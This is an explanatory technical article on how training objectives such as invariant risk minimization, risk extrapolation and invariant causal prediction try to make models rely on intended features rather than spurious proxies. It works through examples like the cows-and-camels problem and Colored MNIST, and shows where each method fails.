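# Can training objectives make models rely on intended features instead of proxies?

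## What is an intended invariance, and why does ordinary training miss it?

Training adjusts a machine-learning model's parameters in small steps to lower a number called the training objective, which is ordinarily the model's average error on labelled examples. A low average error shows that the model's answers fit those examples, but not which property of the input the answers depend on. Designers usually want the answers to depend on a particular property, the *intended feature*, such as the shape of the animal in a photograph or the accuracy of a written reply. The model may instead depend on a *proxy*, a property that predicts the answer in training but may not do so elsewhere. Researchers also call proxies "spurious features" or "shortcuts". An *intended invariance* is the designers' requirement that some change, such as a new background or a new hospital, should not alter the model's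 answer or the rule behind it.

The standard illustration comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), in which a commercial image tagger recognized cows on alpine pasture with 99% confidence but missed or mislabelled cows on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a thought experiment about telling cows from camels when most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand.

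Suppose a training set has 500 images of cows and 500 of camels, and 950 of the 1,000 show the animal on its usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels. A rule that reads only the background labels those 950 correctly. A large network can memorize the labels of the other 50 from an incidental detail in each image, such as a fence post or an odd cloud, which brings training error to zero. New photographs lack the memorized details, so the network has only the background rule to classify them. That rule scores 95% if the new photographs have the same mix of backgrounds, 50% if each animal appears equally often on both, and 0% if every background is swapped. An engineer who tests only on the same mix sees 95% and has little reason to worry. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, calls this pattern "simplify-and-memorize".

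In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) analyzed a linear model whose inputs each have three parts: a core feature that depends on the label, a background feature that agrees with the label in most training examples, and noise unique to that example. The background feature is scaled up so that the model learns it faster. They proved that, in the limit of many examples and weak regularization, the model fits all its training data with or without the noise. Without the noise, it ends up relying on the core feature and classifies new inputs correctly. With enough noise to tell individual examples apart, it classifies new inputs by background. So in this setting, the correlation between background and label does harm only when the model can also memorize the training examples where the two disagree. The researchers also trained a network on Waterbirds, a benchmark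 in which water birds mostly appear over water and land birds over land. Its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 72.6%.

An *environment*, or domain, is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one camera or one hospital. Data are *out of distribution* when their distribution differs from that of the training data. A *representation* φ(X) is the internal description a model computes from the input X, and a final classifier w turns it into a prediction, w(φ(X)). A *nuisance* is a property of the input that should not affect the answer, whether or not it correlates with the answer. In the cow data, the background is both a nuisance and a proxy. A watermark that appears equally often on cows and camels would be only a nuisance. *Empirical risk minimization* (ERM) is ordinary training, which pools all the training data and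 chooses the model with the lowest average error.

The effect also appears in real data. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on images from some of 20 fixed wildlife-camera sites in the American Southwest. It misidentified 19.06% of animals at those sites and 41.04% at sites it had never seen. Cropping each image to the animal, which removed most of the background, lowered these error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new sites was still more than double. Training on far larger and more varied data had not solved the problem by mid-2025. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 types of misleading association from the mistakes of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and the best of 15 vision-language models answered 37.1% of the resulting questions correctly. Because the questions began as one model's errors, that score shows how widely models shared these failures but is weak evidence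 of how often they occur in ordinary use. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still treats reliance on backgrounds as an open problem that leads models to report objects that are not in the picture.

### Equal loss, and what breaks the tie

If we remove the 50 exceptions from the cow data, animal and background agree in every training image. The shape rule and the background rule then give the same answer on every example, so they have the same loss under any loss function. Collecting more images of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) describes this difficulty using the idea of a "true function" that developers have loosely in mind. The training set is compatible with other functions too.

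Putting the exceptions back rules out the pure background rule, but a model can still fit the training data by using the background rule and memorizing the 50 exceptions.

Training tends to break such ties in favour of whichever feature is easiest to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can read it off the input). They built data with one feature that was right 90% of the time and another that was right 85% of the time but was 64 times larger in scale. Nonlinear networks relied on the larger, less reliable feature more than the statistically optimal classifier would, while linear models showed little of this bias. In a version with pictures, a standard image network favoured the object with the larger pixel area even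 when the smaller object predicted the label better. Backgrounds usually fill most of a photograph, which may be part of why they are such effective proxies.

Networks can rely so heavily on a simple feature that they ignore complex ones that are equally predictive. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each fully predictive. Scrambling all the complex features left the networks' score perfect, while scrambling only the simple one reduced it to chance.

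LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, show how this happens in a small case. Their inputs are long strings of +1s and −1s. The label is +1 when the first two entries differ and −1 when they agree, so neither entry alone reveals the label. The third entry is the proxy, which equals the label in all but a small fraction λ of examples. In a two-layer network, the weight on the proxy grows exponentially fast at first. The network soon classifies the majority of examples by a wide margin, so their contribution to the gradient shrinks, leaving little gradient for learning the real rule. If λ shrinks fast enough as the strings get longer, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the proxy agrees with the label and to 0% on the rest. This happens with about as much data as would be enough to learn the real rule if the proxy were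 absent. Every training step uses fresh examples, so the network has no exceptions to memorize, and memorization is evidently not the only way a network comes to rely on a proxy. For a constant λ, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the real rule but also keeps the proxy.

That last result suggests that more data might be the cure, provided some of it contradicts the proxy. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a reason to expect this to work only up to a point. They model a learner as a compressor that picks the rule with the lowest total cost

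L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe rule p, N is the number of examples, and D(p) is the number of bits per example that the rule wastes compared with perfect knowledge of the label's probabilities. Some invented figures show the consequence. Let the background rule take 100 bits to describe and waste 0.3 bits per image, and let the shape rule take 1,100 bits and waste 0.05. The shape rule becomes cheaper at 4,000 images. Now add a third rule, which also works out from fine details which archive a photograph came from and adjusts its guess to that archive's habits. It takes 5,100 bits and wastes nothing. Beyond 80,000 images the third rule wins, and it may fail on photographs from a new archive. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, and the features that trained networks relied on changed in the order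 the theory predicts.

Lopez-Paz says the main counterargument to his own position is that a large enough data set would contain every correlation under every condition, making a special objective unnecessary. He answers that the world keeps producing new environments, so a model in use is always partly out of distribution.

How strongly a network favors simple features also depends on the training recipe. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that higher learning rates reduced reliance on proxies across many data sets and architectures. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares plain stochastic gradient descent with Muon, an optimizer that learns features more evenly. On images of digits in which a single pixel also predicted the label, gradient descent did better when the pixel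 was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright. The choice of learning rate or optimizer changes which features a network learns, but it contains no information about which features the designers wanted.

### Three properties called invariance

To carry that information, an objective has to specify what should stay the same. Researchers use "invariance" for at least three different properties.

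The first concerns single inputs. If g is an edit that should not matter, such as replacing the background, then the output stays the same, so f(g(x)) = f(x). *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021) uses a definition of this type, under which a classifier should give a cluster of cells the same label whichever hospital made the image. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) define a causal version called *counterfactual invariance*, which requires that the prediction would have been the same if the nuisance alone had been different.

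The second property is that the representation as a whole, φ(X), has the same distribution in every environment, which makes it independent of the environment E. An observer who saw only the representations could not tell which camera or hospital they came from.

The third requires that, among inputs with the same representation, the label Y has the same probabilities in every environment. Formally, Y is independent of E given φ(X). A predictor built on such a representation is an *invariant predictor*.

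These differ even in very small examples. In the table below, the environments are two photo archives, A and B. Each archive holds equal numbers of cows and camels in every row except the first.

| What the classifier reads | The two archives | Output survives a background swap | φ(X) independent of E | Y independent of E given φ(X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal shape, always a correct guide | 80% cows in A, 20% in B | yes | no | yes |
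| Coat colour, half the animals being brown | A brown coat means "cow" 90% of the time in A, 60% in B | yes | yes | no |
| Background | Usual background in 95% of A, 60% of B | no | yes | no |
| Background | Usual background in 95% of both | no | yes | yes |
| Nothing (constant output) | No relevant difference | yes | yes | yes |

The first row shows why the second property needs caution. The designers want the model to use shape, but an objective that forces φ(X) to have the same distribution in both archives would penalize shape because one archive has more cows. Arjovsky and colleagues criticize methods that match feature distributions for the same reason. The fourth row shows that the third property cannot expose a bias that both archives share. The last row shows that a model can satisfy all three properties by ignoring its input, so any practical objective must also reward accuracy.

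A common refinement of the second property compares representations within each class, so that cows in A should look like cows in B. This fixes the first row but still does not guarantee a stable relation to the label. Wang, Loog and van Gemert (2020), in *Respecting Domain Relations*, explain why with Bayes' rule:

P(Y | φ, E) = P(φ | Y, E) · P(Y | E) / P(φ | E).

Matching within classes holds constant only the first factor on the right. Suppose cows still make up 80% of archive A and 20% of archive B, and a detector is right 90% of the time for each animal in both archives. When the detector outputs "cow", the animal is a cow 97% of the time in A and 69% in B.

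### What extra information an objective can use

The right definition is useful only if the data can show which features satisfy it. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan et al., 2022) proved that pooled data cannot, in general, show this, even when the features often disagree. In its example, two binary features, X₁ and X₂, match the label 75% and 85% of the time. In one account of how the data arose, X₁ determines the label with 75% reliability in every environment, while X₂ is a by-product of the label that matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second account, X₂ determines the label with 85% reliability in every environment, while X₁ is the by-product and matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. When the two environments are mixed equally, both accounts produce exactly the same data, so the data cannot show whether X₁ or X₂ is the stable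 feature.

Lin and colleagues then built both cases out of coloured digits. EIIL, a method that infers the environments from the behaviour of an ordinarily trained model, reached 67.2% accuracy on new data when digit shape was the stable feature and 17.8% when colour was. A method given the true environment labels reached 66.4% and 84.7%, respectively. EIIL relies on an assumption about which feature is stable, and that assumption held only in the first case.

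So an objective needs something besides inputs and labels. The usual candidates are these:

- **Several environments.** A numerical cow-and-camel problem in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) has the usual background in 95%, 97% and 99% of images in three environments. The link between background and label varies, and the link between animal and label does not. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which seeks a representation for which one classifier is optimal in every training environment, exploits this kind of difference. Where nobody recorded the environments, Lin and colleagues show that times, locations or other side information can sometimes stand in for them.
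- **Matched pairs.** Two images of the same cow, one on grass and one on sand, tell the objective directly what to ignore. Contrastive training uses such pairs.
- **Nuisance labels.** If someone has recorded the background of each image, an objective can penalize any trace of it in the representation or the output.
- **Knowledge of how the data arose.** This determines which penalty is the right one.

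Veitch and colleagues worked out the last point for text. Suppose a model predicts a film review's star rating, and the film's genre is the nuisance. The reviewer's opinion shaped the text, so the label is a cause of the input. A counterfactually invariant prediction must then be independent of genre among reviews with the same rating. Now suppose a model predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will get, and the review's sentiment is the nuisance. Here the text influences the votes. If sentiment and votes are linked through a common cause (book reviewers may be more cheerful, and book buyers more generous with votes), the prediction must be independent of sentiment across all reviews, without holding the number of votes fixed. The two conditions are generally incompatible, and enforcing the wrong one can discard useful information or fail to produce the invariance. Even meeting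 the right condition is not enough. Fawkes (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, showed that although counterfactual invariance implies conditional independence, satisfying conditional independence implies nothing about how close a predictor comes to counterfactual invariance.

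## How can comparing training environments expose a proxy?

Suppose a researcher fits the same kind of model separately in each environment, and one feature's weight differs between environments. That feature's relation to the target is unstable, so there is little reason to trust it in a new environment. A feature whose weight stays the same is a better candidate for the intended one. Several methods build on this observation, and they differ in what they require to stay the same.

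### Testing every set of variables

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, started from a property of causes. Take all the direct causes of a target Y. The distribution of Y given those causes stays the same when something disturbs the rest of the system, provided that nothing acts on Y itself. Their method, *invariant causal prediction* (ICP), looks for sets of variables with this property. In its linear form it works like this:

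1. Pick a set of variables. In each environment, regress Y on them, which means finding the weighted sum that predicts Y with the smallest average squared error.
2. Test whether the weights, and the variance of the errors that remain, are the same in every environment. Reject the set if they differ significantly.
3. Repeat this for every possible set, including the empty one.
4. Report only the variables that belong to every surviving set.

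Peters and colleagues applied the method to gene-knockout experiments, treating undisturbed cells as one environment and cells with a disabled gene as the other. The activity of a gene called YMR321C varied more in the knockout data, so the empty set of predictors failed the test. Once they accounted for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, they found no significant difference between the environments, which makes YPL273W a plausible cause of YMR321C's activity.

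If each test wrongly rejects a valid set at most 5% of the time, the set of true causes survives with at least 95% probability. Whenever it survives, every variable reported in step 4 is a true cause. However, the method often misses true causes. With only one environment, for example, the empty set always fits, so the method reports no causes. Peters and colleagues proved that ICP can identify every cause in a linear system with Gaussian noise if the environments are varied enough. One sufficient condition is that each variable other than Y has an environment in which someone intervened on that variable alone, setting it to a value other than its usual average.

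Researchers also have to choose the environments carefully. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that randomly splitting one data set is useless because both halves have the same distribution. Splitting by Y, or by something that Y influences, can destroy the invariance the method is meant to find. Splitting by something determined before Y, such as the date of collection, is safe.

Two obstacles make ICP impractical for problems like the cow photographs. The first is the number of sets to test, which doubles with every added variable and passes a million at 20. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, proved that even for linear models and two environments, deciding whether any set of variables has the same non-zero weights in both is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every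 such problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of variables. The second obstacle is that a photograph comes as pixels rather than variables such as "shape" and "background", and no single pixel causes the label. A method for images therefore has to learn its features and test their stability at the same time.

### A proxy in three equations

Arjovsky and colleagues used a small linear example to show what such a method must cope with. All the noise terms are independent and average zero, and each environment has its own value of e²:

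- X₁ is random with variance e².
- Y = X₁ + N₁, where the noise N₁ has variance e².
- X₂ = Y + N₂, where the noise N₂ has variance 1.

X₁ causes Y and plays the part of the intended feature. X₂ is a by-product of Y and plays the proxy.

What is the best prediction of Y from both? Someone who knows X₁ is missing only N₁. The difference X₂ − X₁ equals N₁ + N₂, which is a noisy reading of N₁. Since N₁ has variance e² and N₂ has variance 1, the best linear guess at N₁ is the fraction e²/(e²+1) of that difference. So the best predictor is

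Ŷ = X₁ + e²/(e²+1) · (X₂ − X₁) = 1/(e²+1) · X₁ + e²/(e²+1) · X₂.

The weights from regression on both X₁ and X₂ change with the environment, from 0.09 and 0.91 at e² = 10 to 0.05 and 0.95 at e² = 20. Regression on X₂ alone gives the weight e²/(e²+½), which also changes. Only regression on X₁ alone gives the same weight, 1, in every environment.

Ordinary training does not select for this stability. On equal amounts of data from e² = 10 and e² = 20, ERM gives X₂ a weight of 0.94. Minimizing the error in the worse of the two environments, a common method for improving robustness, raises that weight to 0.95, because the worse environment has more noise in Y, which makes X₂ more useful there.

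ICP also fails here. The weight on X₁ is stable across environments, but the error left after predicting from X₁ has variance e², which differs between them. Given enough data, the test in step 2 therefore rejects X₁ along with every other set.

### Invariant risk minimization

IRM drops the requirement that the errors look alike. Write R^e for the risk in environment e, meaning the average loss there. Arjovsky and colleagues posed the following problem:

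minimize Σ_e R^e(w∘φ) over φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of φ has a lower risk than w.

The problem has two levels because checking the constraint for any candidate φ requires solving another minimization in each environment. A noisy environment can have a higher risk, as long as the same w is still best there. In the linear example, φ = X₁ satisfies the constraint with w = 1, but using both variables violates it because the best weights depend on e². Lopez-Paz notes that when the loss is cross-entropy, the usual one for classification, and w can be any function, the constraint amounts to Y being independent of the environment given φ(X).

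Solving the inner problems at every training step would be too slow for a neural network, so the researchers devised an approximation called IRMv1. It fixes w at the number 1 and lets φ produce the whole prediction. It then checks, for each environment, whether multiplying all the predictions by slightly more or slightly less than 1 would lower the risk. If it would, the dummy classifier w = 1 is not optimal there, and the gradient of the risk with respect to w is not zero. IRMv1 adds the square of that gradient to the loss:

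Σ_e [ R^e(φ) + λ · (∂R^e(w·φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ].

The constant λ sets how much invariance counts against accuracy.

In the linear example we can work out what this penalty does. For a predictor aX₁ + bX₂ and squared error, the gradient is

2 · [ e² · (a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² ].

This is a straight line in e², so two environments with different values of e² are enough to expose the proxy. The line can be zero in both only if b² and the expression in round brackets are both zero, which leaves b = 0 with a = 0 or a = 1. The predictor with a = 0 ignores its input and has twice the risk of the one with a = 1, so minimizing the ordinary loss term selects X₁ with weight 1.

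That argument holds only when the penalty is exactly zero, which requires λ to grow without limit. Near the invariant solution, a small weight b on X₂ lowers the training risk in proportion to b, while the penalty can grow as slowly as b⁴. The best predictor therefore still gives the proxy X₂ some weight at any finite λ. With training environments at e² = 10 and 20, that weight is about 0.12 when λ is 10,000.

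Arjovsky and colleagues also proved that, in linear models, invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if there are enough training environments and they differ in sufficiently varied ways. With d inputs and a representation of rank r (roughly, one that keeps r independent combinations of the inputs), enough means more than d − r + d/r. For ten inputs, that is more than 19 environments at rank 1 and more than 7 at rank 5. They had no such theorem for neural networks, and later researchers constructed cases in which IRM fails.

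### Penalizing unequal risks

*Risk extrapolation* takes a simpler route. A model that relies on a proxy usually does better where the proxy is more reliable, so its risk differs between environments. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes penalizing that difference directly. In the version called V-REx, the objective for m training environments is

Σ_e R^e + β · Var(R¹, …, Rᵐ),

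where β sets the strength of the penalty. V-REx may raise the risk in the easiest environment to bring it into line with the others, which looks perverse but can be the only way to make a model give up a proxy.

Suppose colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another, while shape agrees 75% of the time in both. A rule based on colour has error rates of 10% and 20%, and a rule based on shape has an error rate of 25% in both environments. Minimizing the worst training error would select the colour rule, since 20% is less than 25%. V-REx minimizes the total risk plus β times the variance of the risks across environments. With error rates as the risks, the colour rule has a total of 0.30 and a variance of 0.0025, while the shape rule has a total of 0.50 and a variance of zero, so V-REx selects the shape rule once β exceeds 80.

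Equal risks are a good sign of invariance only if the task is equally hard everywhere. In the linear example it isn't, and V-REx goes badly wrong. The risk of aX₁ + bX₂ is

e² · [ (1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)² ] + b²,

which is the same in every environment only if a = 0 and b = 1. So a strong V-REx penalty leads to a predictor that uses X₂ alone, with a risk of exactly 1 everywhere. It discards the cause and keeps the proxy. This fits the experiments in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, where the method did poorly on linear tasks in which the noise in Y varied and IRM succeeded. The paper's proof that equal risks lead to the causes of Y accordingly assumes that this noise is constant.

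### Is the invariant predictor the best one to use?

Identifying the stable predictor does not by itself give a reason to use it. The optimal predictor at e² = 4 is 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂. Its error is 0.2N₁ − 0.8N₂, so its mean squared error is 0.04e² + 0.64. The invariant predictor, X₁, has a mean squared error of e². In the environment in the last row of the table, X₂ has changed sign, so X₂ = −(Y + N₂).

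| New environment | 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂ | X₁ alone | X₂ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| e² = 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 1 |
| e² = 4 | 0.80 | 4 | 1 |
| e² = 100 | 4.64 | 100 | 1 |
| e² = 4, X₂ with reversed sign | 23.84 | 4 | 33 |

As long as X₂ is still Y plus noise of variance 1, dropping the proxy usually increases error. The mixed predictor is worse than the invariant predictor, X₁, only when e² is below ⅔, and then by at most 0.64. The invariant predictor's weights are stable across environments, but if e² can be anything from 0 to 100, its worst error is 100, compared with 4.64 for the mixed predictor.

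Arjovsky and colleagues allow more drastic changes than the sign reversal, including environments in which X₂ is set to a million. The mixed predictor then has a squared error of about 640 billion, and a predictor with any other non-zero weight on X₂ can be made to fail as badly. If the mechanism that produces the proxy can change freely, only predictors that ignore X₂ have a bounded worst-case error, and the best of these gives X₁ a weight of 1. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) contains a general version of this result. In a linear setting, the causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error if interventions can make the inputs vary without limit in every direction.

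Whether to use the invariant predictor therefore depends on what we expect to change. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, object that real disturbances "are seldom arbitrarily large", and that full protection against them reduces accuracy in milder cases. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) makes the same point about medical data, where full protection would mean preparing for every conceivable policy on ordering lab tests. For small enough changes, ordinary training may do better. In our example, if new environments have e² = 4 and some of them reverse the sign of X₂, X₁ alone has the lower average error only if more than 14% of them reverse it. Gu and colleagues make the argument with images of cows and camels. If the usual background appears in 95% of images in one environment and 70% in another, an invariant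 model ignores the background. This is the right choice if the next environment reverses the pattern, but it may discard useful information if the background still matches the animal more than half the time.

Some methods let the user choose a point in between. Anchor regression uses a recorded variable, the anchor, that marks where the data came from. It splits the prediction error into the part that the anchor can explain and the rest, then multiplies the first part by γ. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary regression. Higher values protect against larger shifts of the kind seen in training, and under certain conditions the solution approaches the causal weights as γ grows. Gu and colleagues propose another compromise, which penalizes a variable's weight more heavily when predictions involving that variable vary more across environments.

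A feature can also be stable across environments without being a cause of the label. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example with two training environments and a new one. A classifier that used only the causes of the label had an error rate of 20% in all three. A classifier that also used an unstable feature had error rates of 1% and 4% in training and 49% in the new environment. A classifier that used only an effect of the label had the lowest error rate in the new environment, 4%, because the mechanism behind that effect had not changed. But stability across two environments does not guarantee that a mechanism will hold in a third, so relying on such a feature requires either outside knowledge or accepting the risk that its mechanism will change.

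### Coloured digits

In Colored MNIST, the experiment that made IRM well known, the proxy is colour, and its relationship to the label changes sharply at test time. Arjovsky and colleagues built the dataset from a standard collection of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so that even a perfect reader of digits would be right only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

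The table gives accuracies from their experiment, together with results that *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports for V-REx and for minimizing the worst training risk.

| Training method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Minimizing the worst training risk | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
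| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

ERM learned to classify by colour. Its training accuracy is slightly above the 85% that colour alone would give, presumably because the network memorized some of the exceptions. IRM's accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's in training but about 50 points higher on the test environment, within about six points of the grayscale model, which had no colour information. The only evidence available to IRM that colour was the nuisance was that colour predicted the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other.

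The size of the gain depends on the test environment, which reverses the usual link between colour and label. A rule based on colour alone would beat a perfect shape rule in any new environment where colour agreed with the label more than 75% of the time.

The results are also sensitive to details of the set-up. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* describes variants in which the training environments also differed in their mix of classes, digits or shades of colour. V-REx did better than IRM on all three. The search covered 340 random combinations of training settings for each level of imbalance. In some strongly imbalanced cases IRM never beat chance, while V-REx did so in only 2% to 24% of attempts, depending on the variant. Finding a combination that works is much easier with access to the test set, and the same paper marks some of the Colored MNIST accuracies as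 tuned on it. An engineer who faces a truly new environment has no such set, and when later comparisons chose settings without one, IRM's advantage over ERM largely disappeared.

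## When does invariant risk minimization fail?

Two environments were enough to expose the proxy in the three-equation example, partly because there was only one. A photograph has many proxies, such as background colour, lighting and season. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* how many environments IRM needs as the number of proxies grows.

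### More proxies than environments

In their model, the label y is +1 or −1, and every feature is a multiple of y plus noise. The multiple is the same in all environments for an intended feature, but for a proxy it varies and may change sign. They assume unlimited data from each training environment, so sampling error doesn't affect the results.

Suppose there is one intended feature, equal to y plus noise, and two proxies. In environment A, the first proxy is y plus noise and the second is 0.5y plus noise. In environment B, the two are swapped. All the noise terms are independent and have variance 1. Each proxy's relationship to y changes between environments, but their sum is 1.5y plus noise of variance 2 in both. The best classifier gives the sum the same weight in A and B, so the sum satisfies IRM's constraint.

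The table gives the accuracy of three classifiers when the two classes are equally common. In the new environment, the proxies are −y and −0.5y plus noise.

| What the classifier reads | A and B | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Intended feature | 84% | 84% |
| Sum of the proxies | 86% | 14% |
| Both | 93% | 47% |

All three classifiers satisfy the constraint in A and B. IRM picks the one with the lowest training loss, which uses both the intended feature and the proxy. Even the classifier that ignores the intended feature has a lower training loss than the invariant one.

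In general, IRM needs more training environments than proxies to find the invariant predictor. IRM cannot detect a weighted sum of the proxies if its strength, relative to the noise variance, is the same in every training environment. This condition gives one equation per environment. With d_e proxies, the unknowns are the d_e weights and the common strength. If there are d_e or fewer environments, the equations always have a nonzero solution, and IRM's best linear predictor relies on proxies. If there are more, only zero weights solve the equations, barring special coincidences, and IRM succeeds. This threshold is lower than the one Arjovsky and colleagues proved, which depends on the number of inputs, but Rosenfeld and colleagues still think few real problems will meet it.

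A neural network can also keep the IRMv1 penalty low while still relying on proxies. The proxies in each photograph can be treated as a point in a space with d_e dimensions, where the points from each environment cluster around two centres, one for each class. Rosenfeld and colleagues draw a ball around every centre, wide enough to hold nearly all the training points. Their representation outputs only the intended features for points inside the balls, but for points outside it also outputs the proxies, which the classifier then uses just as ERM would. With 100 proxies, balls with a radius about 40% larger than a point's typical distance from its centre leave out at most four training examples in a million. The penalty is then tiny, and the predictor looks invariant on almost any training set. In a new environment whose centres lie far enough from the old ones, nearly every point falls outside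 the balls and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the link between strong proxies and the label has also reversed, the predictor's error rate can exceed 97%.

This proves that the objective permits such a predictor, but not that gradient descent would find one. The construction also needs environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can in effect memorize where the training data lie. Training environments that covered every plausible case would prevent the problem, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ERM to do about as well as IRM then. Their results extend to V-REx and several other alternatives to IRM.

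### When the intended feature settles the label

Invariant risk minimization can fail no matter how many training environments it has. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) showed this for problems in which the intended features contain all the input's information about the label, as an animal's shape does in most photographs.

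Let x₁ be 1 for a cow's shape and 0 for a camel's, and let x₂ be 1 for grass and 0 for sand. A rule that answers "cow" whenever x₁ + 0.9x₂ exceeds 0.95 classifies all four combinations of animal and background correctly. It therefore makes no errors in any training environment, however often cows appear on grass and camels on sand. No classifier can do better, so the rule satisfies IRM's constraint when loss is measured by error rate. But it still uses the background, so it would call a camel a cow in a jungle green enough that x₂ is 2.

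Ahuja and colleagues fix this with an *information bottleneck*, a preference for representations that retain less about the input. Among invariant predictors with low error, they choose the one with the least entropy, which is roughly the number of bits needed to record its output. Recording the shape alone takes 1 bit. Adding the background raises this to about 1.47 bits if the two agree 90% of the time, so the bottleneck discards the background. The practical version penalizes the variance of the model's output instead, because entropy is hard to optimize.

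On the numerical cow-and-camel problem from *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, adding an information bottleneck to IRM reduced its error rate from 45% to zero with three environments. With six environments, the error was still 43% when the bottleneck was added to IRM, but 2% when it was added to ERM. So the bottleneck produced the improvement here, and the invariance penalty could interfere with it. Other problems require both, because the stable rule may take more bits than the proxy. For example, if the label depends on whether two features differ, the bottleneck alone would favor a one-bit proxy that predicts the label well.

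The repair lets the proxies take values never seen in training, but it assumes that the intended features stay within the range seen in training. Ahuja and colleagues proved that linear classification requires some limit of this kind. If the training data leave a gap between the classes, several boundaries fit equally well, and no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the right answer for inputs on which those boundaries disagree. Their guarantee for linear regression with partly informative features still requires more than twice as many environments as input dimensions.

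### A penalty that checks too little

The failures above affect the principle behind IRM. Its practical approximation, IRMv1, has a further weakness because it checks only whether rescaling all the predictions would lower the loss. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced Colored MNIST to two binary features to see what this check misses.

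The label Y, the shape X₁ and the colour X₂ are each +1 or −1. X₁ differs from Y 10% of the time in both training environments, while X₂ differs from Y 20% of the time in one and 25% in the other. Because the problem is symmetric, reversing the signs of both inputs reverses the sign of a predictor's output, so two numbers can describe the predictor. Let a be its output when X₁ and X₂ are both +1, and b its output when X₁ is +1 and X₂ is −1. A predictor that ignores colour has a = b.

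Write β for the rate at which colour disagrees with the label. With squared error, the gradient in the IRMv1 penalty is zero when

(0.9 − 0.8β)a² + (0.1 + 0.8β)b² = (0.9 − β)a + (β − 0.1)b.

For this to hold at two values of β, the terms containing β must balance separately, so 0.8(b² − a²) = b − a. There are two ways to satisfy this:

- **a = b.** The full equation then gives 0, which is the predictor that ignores its input, or 0.8, which is the invariant predictor.
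- **a + b = 1.25.** The full equation then gives a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, or the same numbers swapped. Both of these predictors depend on colour.

IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty weight λ selects the predictor with a = 0.956 because that predictor has the lowest average training loss of the four. The table compares all four, using half the mean squared error as the loss.

| Predictor | β = 0.2 (training) | β = 0.25 (training) | β = 0.9 (new) |
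|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Invariant predictor | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 does worse than ERM in the new environment because its two errors cancel in training. At β = 0.2, the average label is 0.946 when shape and colour are both +1, so IRMv1's output of 0.956 is slightly too high. When only the shape is +1, the average label is 0.385, so its output of 0.294 is too low. Multiplying both outputs by the same number would improve one and worsen the other. A classifier that could adjust each output separately would fix both, but it would need different adjustments at β = 0.25, so this predictor does not satisfy the exact form of IRM.

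More environments of this kind do not help. The equation is linear in β, so a predictor that satisfies it at two values satisfies it at all of them. In this example only the model's confidence suffers, since all three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers. The extra solutions exist only when shape disagrees with the label less than about 14.6% of the time (or more than 85.4%). In the original Colored MNIST, the benchmark that made IRM popular, the rate is 25%, so the problem could not appear there. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with the lower rate, IRMv1 lost its advantage and did about as well as ERM. A penalty proposed in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) is stricter in one respect, because it combines a separate condition for every threshold of the prediction.

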